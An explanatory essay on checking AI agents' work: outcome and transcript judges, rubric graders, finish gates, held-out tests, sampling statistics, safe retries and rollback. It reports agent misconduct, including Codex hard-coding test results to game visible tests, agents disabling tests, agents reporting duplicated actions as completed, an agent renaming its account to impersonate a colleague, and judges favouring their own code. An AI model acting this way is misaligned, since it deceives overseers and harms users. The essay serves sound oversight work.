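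Inspecting the outcome helped most in the browser, where a record of clicks doesn't show what each click changed. It gave no advantage on OS-Harm, where in some runs the agent did harm by obeying a malicious instruction but left nothing changed at the end. The comparison also somewhat favors the outcome judge, because it averaged 24.1 tool calls per run on OS-Harm while the transcript judge answered in a single step.

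The judge with both kinds of evidence made only 12.6 tool calls per run. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge given an account of what happened stops checking for itself, and recommend keeping two separate judges. The combined judge clearly checked less, but it found about as many harms as the judge that saw only the outcome, so the effect on accuracy is unclear. Separate judges also raise more false alarms. On OS-Harm, at least one of the two objected to 15 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the transcript judge alone.

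In a smaller experiment, the agent ran the same command with the same result each time, and only the wording of its task changed. The transcript judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs when the task asked for a confirmation of compliance, and in 1 of 6 when the task also described the action as authorized. The outcome judge caught it in all 6 runs in both cases. With so few runs, the difference for the transcript judge isn't statistically significant, but the outcome judge is never shown such wording, so it can't be misled by it.

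The outcome judge couldn't distinguish a deleted document from one that had never existed, because it had no snapshot from before the run. It also missed a keylogger that hadn't yet recorded anything at the time of the check.

Researchers often use the term "agent-as-a-judge" for a judge that investigates. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a judge that carries out explicit checks and uses the results in its verdict. Those checks may include inspecting files or exchanging critiques with another judge, so a grader with this name may not have seen the outcome.

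In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge that also has the transcript. They restored the state each agent had left, if there was one, and asked judges whether the work was right. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, these weaker models did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1, the highest of the 13 models tested without tools.

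There is still plenty of room for improvement. If half of a set of runs are successes, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 score of 67. Allowing more rounds of tool use improved the scores, but allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help.

### A fresh copy or a different model

Having a fresh copy of a model review work without seeing the reasoning behind it may help less than one would expect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had a model review 30 pieces of its own code and writing, which contained 150 planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%.

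Song then tried other models on the same material in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The strongest, GPT-5.4, did not perform significantly differently from a fresh copy of the original model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than a fresh copy of Claude.

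A fresh copy may also favor its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. Most judges were more likely to wrongly pass code they had written themselves than code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, although only about 3% of its verdicts were wrong overall. On separate instruction-following tasks, a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

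Hiding who wrote the work does little to stop judges from favoring their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written them. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%.

For code, better evidence can make much of this irrelevant. Pombal and colleagues knew which verdicts were wrong because a program can run the tests, and a judge that could also run them wouldn't have to guess.

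### Anthropic's Outcomes grader

The Outcomes grader works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The process has six steps:

1. The developer supplies a description of the task for the worker agent and a rubric for the grader.
2. The worker agent does the work and stops.
3. The software starts a grader in a separate context window, meaning that it has its own conversation. The grader has the rubric, the finished work and the worker agent's tools, but can't see the worker agent's reasoning.
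4. The grader gives a verdict on each criterion and explains any failure.
5. The worker agent receives the explanation and revises the work.
6. A new grader checks the whole thing again. The process ends when every criterion passes or the run reaches its limit, which is three rounds by default and at most 20.

In Nowicki and Bhat's example, the agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The task description listed seven topics, including the finances of a named charging company. The rubric was more specific and required the company's profit or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the report itself on the website of the SEC, the US financial regulator. The grader also had to open every source, find the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

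The first draft of the brief cited a news article for the charging company EVgo's loss and gave no figure for demand charges, the fees utilities base on peak power use. The grader rejected it on both points. The agent added a figure and found an EVgo document on the SEC's website, but it was an earnings press release filed as an exhibit. A grader that looked only at the web address would probably have accepted it, but this one opened the document, identified it as a press release and sent the brief back. The third draft cited the annual report and passed. The whole run took about 13 minutes.

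Even the final verdict was too generous. The rubric required each quotation to support its claim, but the quotation for EVgo's loss is the heading of a financial table and doesn't contain the loss. The rubric also called for the latest report, but the brief used 2024 figures in a run that took place in May 2026, when the 2025 report would normally have been out.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop in the company's tests, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separate grader rather than the rubric or the chance to revise.

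### Why a vague rubric passes everything

Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders usually fail by approving whatever they receive. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph about them and pass the brief without opening a source. The grader has to look for a specific number if the rubric requires a dollar figure per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. Vague criteria also make the verdicts of Anthropic's grader inconsistent, because it scores each criterion separately.

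They recommend specifying what counts as proof but leaving the method to the grader. If a rubric names a command that isn't available, the check may never run. A rubric should also rule out likely shortcuts, list what to ignore and ask for feedback that the worker agent can act on. For the login bug, that might look like this:

```
1. The repair is on the server's main branch.
   Proof: the branch's current commit hash and the login code there.
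2. Both password tests pass on that commit.
   Proof: test output that names both tests.
Do not accept the agent's report or its earlier test output as proof.
Ignore code style and faults that were there before the task.
For each failure, state what is missing and what to do about it.
```

Writing a rubric from scratch is hard, so Nowicki and Bhat suggest giving Claude a good example of the finished product, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into criteria.

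### LangChain's grader

LangChain's *Grading rubrics* describes a similar cycle of grading and revision, but its grader judges from the transcript alone unless the developer gives it tools. A developer could therefore write the rubric above, choose a different company's model as the grader, and still get a verdict based on the agent's own account. Without tools, the grader might decline to pass work that lacks proof, but it couldn't obtain the proof itself.

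*Introducing Rubrics* (Seshadri and Runkle, 2026) shows how a grader with a tool can catch an error in code that looks right. An agent wrote a function that finds duplicates in a list, and the grader had a tool that runs four tests. One test failed because the function crashed on a list that contained other lists. The agent fixed this on its second attempt.

That tool tests whatever code the grader passes to it as text. This works for a function that exists only in the conversation. For the login bug, the grader could copy the repaired code out of the transcript, run the tests and pass the work while the server's main branch still had the old code. To catch this, the tool would have to fetch the code from main.

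### What programs and people do best

A program is the best grader for an exact fact about the outcome. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared grades with human verdicts on 120 runs of desktop tasks and found that programs agreed on 113, while a model judge agreed on 95. The programs read the exact state of each application, while the judge used the transcript and screenshots. Some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. A model that could read the cells might have done much better, so the result is as much evidence for reading the state as for using programs.

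Grading programs fail when an agent does something the programmer didn't foresee. Some of the fixed checks in Setia and colleagues' tasks looked for a stolen file in one place under one name, and missed it if the agent had saved it elsewhere. On four tasks that left the target open, the fixed checks caught one of the four harms, while the model judge that had tools and the transcript caught all four. Setia and colleagues suggest running a model judge once over a wide range of tasks to find such gaps, then writing programs to cover them.

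People are best at deciding what the task meant and whether the result is good enough, but they sometimes disagree with each other. The Universal Verifier's verdicts matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other, so some of its apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

People can also judge only what they see. People labeled OS-Harm from transcripts, so some of the outcome judge's false alarms may have been real harms that the labelers couldn't see. Similarly, a developer who reads "fixed, committed and pushed" and approves the work without checking the main branch knows no more than a model that does the same.

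## What a pass or a fail proves and what to do next

A grader can look at the right evidence and still pass bad work. How much a pass should reassure the developer depends on how often the grader passes good work and how often it passes bad work. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) published the counts needed to calculate both rates for a grader they built at Salesforce.

### A gate that passed most of the bad work

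The worker agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 long desktop tasks, such as importing events into a calendar or updating customer records. When it declared a task finished, a *finish gate* started, which was a fresh model session with only the original instruction and access to the machine, with editing blocked. It didn't receive the right answer or the worker agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping.

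The gate had to find the file or database that the task named, and it couldn't accept evidence from a separate file the worker agent had made. In one run, the Downloads folder held a copy of all 14 calendar events, but the calendar's own storage held only 8, so the gate rejected the work. After a rejection, the worker agent learned what was missing and tried again, for up to three rounds.

The worker agent declared 105 of the 108 tasks finished. These were the gate's final verdicts on them:

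| Final verdict | Fully successful | Not fully successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 | 96 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 76 | 105 |

Of all 105 runs, 27.6% were fully successful. The rate was 29.2% among the 96 runs that passed, so a pass barely improved the odds of full success. Only 1 of the 9 runs that failed was fully successful (11.1%).

The general rule is that a verdict multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of two rates:

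odds after = odds before × P(verdict if the work is good) / P(verdict if it is bad)

The gate passed 97% of the good runs and 89% of the others, so a pass multiplied the odds that a run was good by only 1.08. A fail multiplied those odds by about a third. But only nine runs failed, and nine runs picked at random would include at most one good run about 23% of the time, so the low success rate among the fails could be luck.

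The table also leaves out the gate's most useful effect, because it shows only the verdicts after retries. The gate sent back 28 runs at least once, and 6 of them ended in full success. When Yang and colleagues removed the gate, full successes fell from 29 of the 108 tasks (26.9%) to 25 (23.1%), and average partial credit fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. The four-task difference could be partly chance, but it fits with the six successful retries.

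So the gate probably improved the work, even though its final pass was little evidence that any one run was right. By then the worker agent had often fixed the faults the gate could recognize, and the gate couldn't recognize most of those that remained. At least 19 of the 28 retried runs eventually passed, and at least 13 of those still weren't fully right.

The 79 tasks without full success still earned about 48% of the available credit on average, so much of that work was partly useful. A pass from the gate is almost no evidence that a result is perfect, but the figures don't show how well the gate separated nearly finished work from worthless work.

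### When the grader repeats the worker's mistake

The gate was good at detecting files that were missing, unsaved or in the wrong place. But Yang and colleagues sorted the 79 unsuccessful tasks by cause, and the largest group, 38 tasks, failed because of wrong values or misread instructions. Another 14 had faults that this kind of check could have caught but didn't. Most of the others involved ambiguous instructions or things the model couldn't handle, such as audio and video.

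Suppose a user asks for the total of the March invoices, meaning those paid in March, but the worker agent adds up those issued in March. The gate opens the same spreadsheet, reads the instruction the same way and gets the same total. Yang and colleagues call this a *common-mode failure*, because one misreading makes both the work and the check wrong. Confident explanations misled some of the judges that read transcripts, but that can't be the cause here, because the gate never saw the worker agent's explanation.

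The gate did catch some wrong values. In one task, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads again from the sources and found that the worker agent had taken one status from an outdated record, while a newer email gave a different one. The worker agent then corrected the error. Repeating the work can therefore catch a slip, but it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the grader shares.

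A better check uses something the worker agent's reading couldn't have affected. For the invoices, this might be a total the accountant had already worked out. For the login bug, it is the two password tests, as long as the developer wrote them and the agent didn't change them.

### Work fitted to the check

Even a correct answer key can mislead if the worker agent has seen it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each job came with a written specification and visible tests, which mostly tried one feature at a time. The researchers kept back a second set of tests that combined these features but required nothing beyond the specification.

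One job was to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler only recognized each test program and output the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run. The software managing the run made many attempts and chose among them by their scores on the visible tests. It discarded the real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, in favor of the lookup table. A developer who generates many versions and keeps the one with the best test score runs the same risk.

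Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", which usually means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The term seems too broad here, since an agent that honestly tried and failed to connect the features would produce the same gap.

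A check can also leave out a whole kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed all of a well-known collection of over 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's held-out tests. The collection tested only whether valid programs worked, while nearly all the compiler's failures on SpecBench involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that takes two.

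Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. The gap between visible and held-out scores shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 for one database job, but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Passing the held-out tests doesn't prove a program is correct either, because they cover only some of the ways people might use it.

For the login bug, the developer could show the agent the two password tests and hold back a third that tries a password containing only spaces. If the third test fails and the developer tells the agent why, it is no longer a held-out test. The next version may handle spaces but still fail on other cases the developer forgot to mention, so checking it properly requires a new test.

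### The 474 deleted files

A check of a few items can miss a large fault even if nobody has tailored the work to pass it. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* is one user's account of asking an agent to tidy a folder of notes. The agent moved the bookmarks from the notes into a table and deleted 474 files. The user counted the deletions, opened four files the agent said it had kept, compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and found no mismatches.

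Later that night, a separately written program found that the agent's conversion had taken only the first web address from each note. Ninety notes contained more than one. Recovering the missing addresses increased the table from 723 rows to 919.

Checking more rows wouldn't have revealed this, because a missing address has no row to check. The user needed to start from the original notes. If the 90 notes were all among the 474 deleted files, a random sample of eight deleted files would have had about an 82% chance of including at least one of the notes.

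If a share p of the original items is missing or wrong, the chance that n random items all look fine is about (1 − p)ⁿ. If 10% are lost, eight items all look fine 43% of the time, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29 items, or 299 if only 1% are lost.

A program can compare every original web address with the new table, so there is little reason to rely on a sample. It has to compare the addresses themselves, because totals can match by accident. The user's account includes an exercise with five invented notes, in which one faulty conversion has the right number of rows and distinct addresses but one wrong address. Sampling is more useful for questions that a person has to judge, such as whether a summary keeps the meaning of a note.

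A job can also be unfinished even when each part of it was done correctly. On the same night, the user had eight agents convert one code repository each. All eight succeeded and reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document with all the results. Each had avoided touching the others' work. Every repository would have passed a check, so somebody also had to check the document.

### What a clean run of checks shows

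If a company checks 30 randomly chosen refunds and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could still be well above zero. By the *rule of three*, if n independent checks find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 refunds. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

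The rule follows from the sampling formula. The largest error rate p that would produce n clean results at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and when p is small, it is close to 3/n. For very small samples, 3/n is slightly too high. After eight clean checks it gives 37.5%, while the exact answer is 31%.

The 10% is an upper limit, so it isn't a good estimate of how many refunds are wrong. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations about decisions. A company that assumed 10% of its refunds were wrong might pay for far more checking than it needed.

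One recommended approach is to start from a *prior*, what one already believes about the error rate, and update it with the results. A prior that treats every error rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 3.1% after 30 clean checks. Another common prior, also supposed to assume very little, gives 1.6%. A prior based on real information, such as the error rate on last month's refunds, is better than either.

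The rule also assumes that each check would catch any error. StateAct's gate failed only 8 of the 76 runs that weren't fully successful. Thirty passes in a row from a gate like that wouldn't rule out that 80% of the work was wrong.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 7% of an agent's refund claims are false, a check of the payment records catches 95% of those, and catching one saves $20 in complaints and staff time. The check is then worth about $1.33 per refund. A database query costs much less than that, while ten minutes of an employee's time costs more.

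L is the loss that somebody can still prevent. If the agent has done something irreversible, L may be much smaller than the total harm. False alarms also add to the work of checking, because somebody has to investigate them or redo good work.

A check can be worthwhile even when p is small, if a lot depends on the answer. The user with the 474 deleted files also returned to a project whose notes listed 14 repositories still to convert. A check that took about two minutes showed that some no longer needed converting and that others had appeared since. Agents working from the old list would have been sent to the wrong places.

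*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* points out that a check has value only if the result could change what happens next. In its example, an agent has a customer's address from 60 days ago and must decide whether to ship something there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, a $1 check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs $5. The paper's formulas then give three different decisions, depending on how much the company would lose by sending the parcel to the wrong place:

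| Loss if the address is wrong | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about $21 | Ship without checking |
| About $21 to $310 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
| Above about $310 | Decline without checking |

Even a free check would be pointless for a very cheap parcel. An address that fails the check still has a 50% chance of being right, so when the possible loss is under $10, it makes sense to ship anyway.

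At the other extreme, when the check passes, there is still a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong. For a parcel worth thousands of dollars, that risk is too high to take to avoid a $5 loss, so the company would decline regardless of the result. A perfectly reliable check at the same price would be worth running for any expensive parcel.

Timing also affects how useful a check is. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared checking a coding agent's next move at different points. The agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when it was checked only as it was finishing (4% of steps), at 1.29 times the basic cost, and 75.0% when it was checked every fifth step (21% of steps). The difference is small, but it gives no reason to think that frequent checks are better than a few well-placed ones.

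### Spotify's judge

A fail shows that the outcome and the check disagree, but the check may be wrong. Spotify faced this problem when it added a language-model judge to Honk, its agent for making similar code changes across thousands of programs. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how software first built and tested the agent's code. The judge then compared the change with the original instruction, mainly to catch agents that did more than they were asked, for example by disabling unreliable tests.

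The judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent corrected course in about half of those.

Spotify hadn't formally evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many vetoes were right. A successful correction doesn't show that the veto was right either, because an agent can get a mistaken judge's approval by removing something the task needed. To find out, Spotify could have had engineers review a random sample of the vetoes and a sample of the changes the judge approved.

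Spotify later dropped the judge because it was too rigid and blocked valid changes, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), an article about a talk by two Spotify employees. As the models improved, Spotify found that verification steps in the agent's instructions were enough. The agent now sends its code to a separate service that builds and tests it, and opens a pull request only if everything passes.

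A change can pass all those tests and still do the wrong thing, which Spotify considers the most serious failure. Human reviewers may catch it, but they now have much more to read. In June, Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reported a 76% increase in pull requests. The company automatically merges those it considers safe and directs its reviewers to the changes where their judgment matters most.

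### Limiting retries

If a fail verdict is correct, the easiest response is to tell the worker agent what is wrong and let it try again. This often works, but results from StateAct and Spotify suggest that it fails at least as often. Of StateAct's 28 retried runs, 6 ended in full success, and about half of Spotify's vetoed sessions never recovered.

More attempts also give the agent more chances to satisfy the check without fixing the problem. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and held-out scores persisted as agents kept working, and in some settings it grew. A limit such as StateAct's three rounds is therefore sensible. If the work still fails after that, a person should look at both the work and the check, because the task may be impossible or the grader may be wrong.

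### Repeating an action that had succeeded

A retry is riskier when the task changes something outside the agent's own files. Suppose a check finds no refund, so the developer tells the agent to issue the refund again. If the first request is still being processed, the customer may get two refunds. This is worse than when the refund has gone through and only the reply was lost, because then the records will show the refund.

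*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested both situations in simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Across the models tested, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again created a duplicate.

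Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee a job is done exactly once if nobody knows how long a request can take. To finish the job when the first request has died, an agent must eventually stop waiting and send another. Suppose it waits ten minutes. A request that takes an hour looks the same as a dead one for those ten minutes, so the agent sends another and both go through.

If the service publishes a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check. Otherwise, the best protection against duplicates is an identifier that lets the service detect repeated requests. When Li gave every service this feature, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original identifier created a duplicate. The remaining problems came from agents that left the identifier off the first request or changed it on the retry.

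Under the rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified if there is proof that the first attempt has ended with no effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same identifier will do nothing new. A search that finds no refund satisfies neither condition.

Models don't always follow the rule, even when the prompt explains how the identifier works. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid identifier and an invalid one. The model reused the valid one in 39 of 40 cases when they labeled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labeled it "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models got all 40 right with either label. Having ordinary software attach the identifier is safer than leaving the choice to the model.

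Preventing a duplicate does not show whether the action happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system that crashed before it received the result of an action. When the system used identifiers but ran no check after the crash, it created no duplicates in 100 trials but left the result unresolved in all 100. Adding the check resolved every case.

In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. A check that only looks for a refund would also pass if there were two, so the postcondition should require exactly one refund.

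### Undoing the work

Undoing the work is sometimes better than repairing it. If the login fix breaks the password-reset page, the developer can revert the commit and start again. Git's history also made it possible to recover the missing web addresses after the agent deleted the 474 files.

Restoring the agent itself to an earlier point is often not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Claude made these judgments from the transcripts, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

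Such a restore can leave the effects of a mistake in place, as one of their examples shows. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to its state before the mistake would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

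Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. In 31% of the 95 runs, an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. A person or program therefore needs to be responsible for acting on a failed check.

### Compensating for what nobody can undo

Some actions have no undo, only a second action that makes up for the first. Canceling a flight is an example, since the airline may keep a fee. Database researchers call a series of steps with such paired actions a *saga*. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the idea to agents. Their software records every tool call and knows, for example, that `cancelFlight` compensates for `bookFlight`. When a call fails, it does the following:

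1. If the problem looks temporary, it tries the call again, with pauses between attempts.
2. If that doesn't work, it looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, it works backward through the log and compensates for each completed action.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, the software would cancel the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers from the log. It would cancel in reverse order because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

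The weak point is that when the software can't find a compensating tool, it assumes the original action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. An email usually has no "unsend", so the software would treat a message to the wrong customer as harmless. The right response is probably another email, and somebody has to decide what it should say.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that, before an agent starts, its actions be sorted by whether it can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group need explicit authorization. This is more useful than discovering after a failed check that an action can't be undone.

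Compensation can also cause new problems if others have acted in the meantime. Reverting the login fix may break code that a colleague has since built on it. Even when compensation works, it doesn't erase what happened. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

### Correcting what the agent remembers

A revert makes memories such as "main has the login fix" stale. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates such claims about the undone state from lessons that are still useful. "The fix broke the password-reset page" is worth keeping because it may stop the agent from making the same change again.

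Correcting the memory doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. *Always-On Agents* found that the ability to trace and reverse decisions based on a false memory was the rarest capability it surveyed. If the agent closed a security ticket because it wrongly remembered that the fix was on main, somebody has to reopen that ticket, and it will be much easier to find if the agent recorded which memory it relied on.
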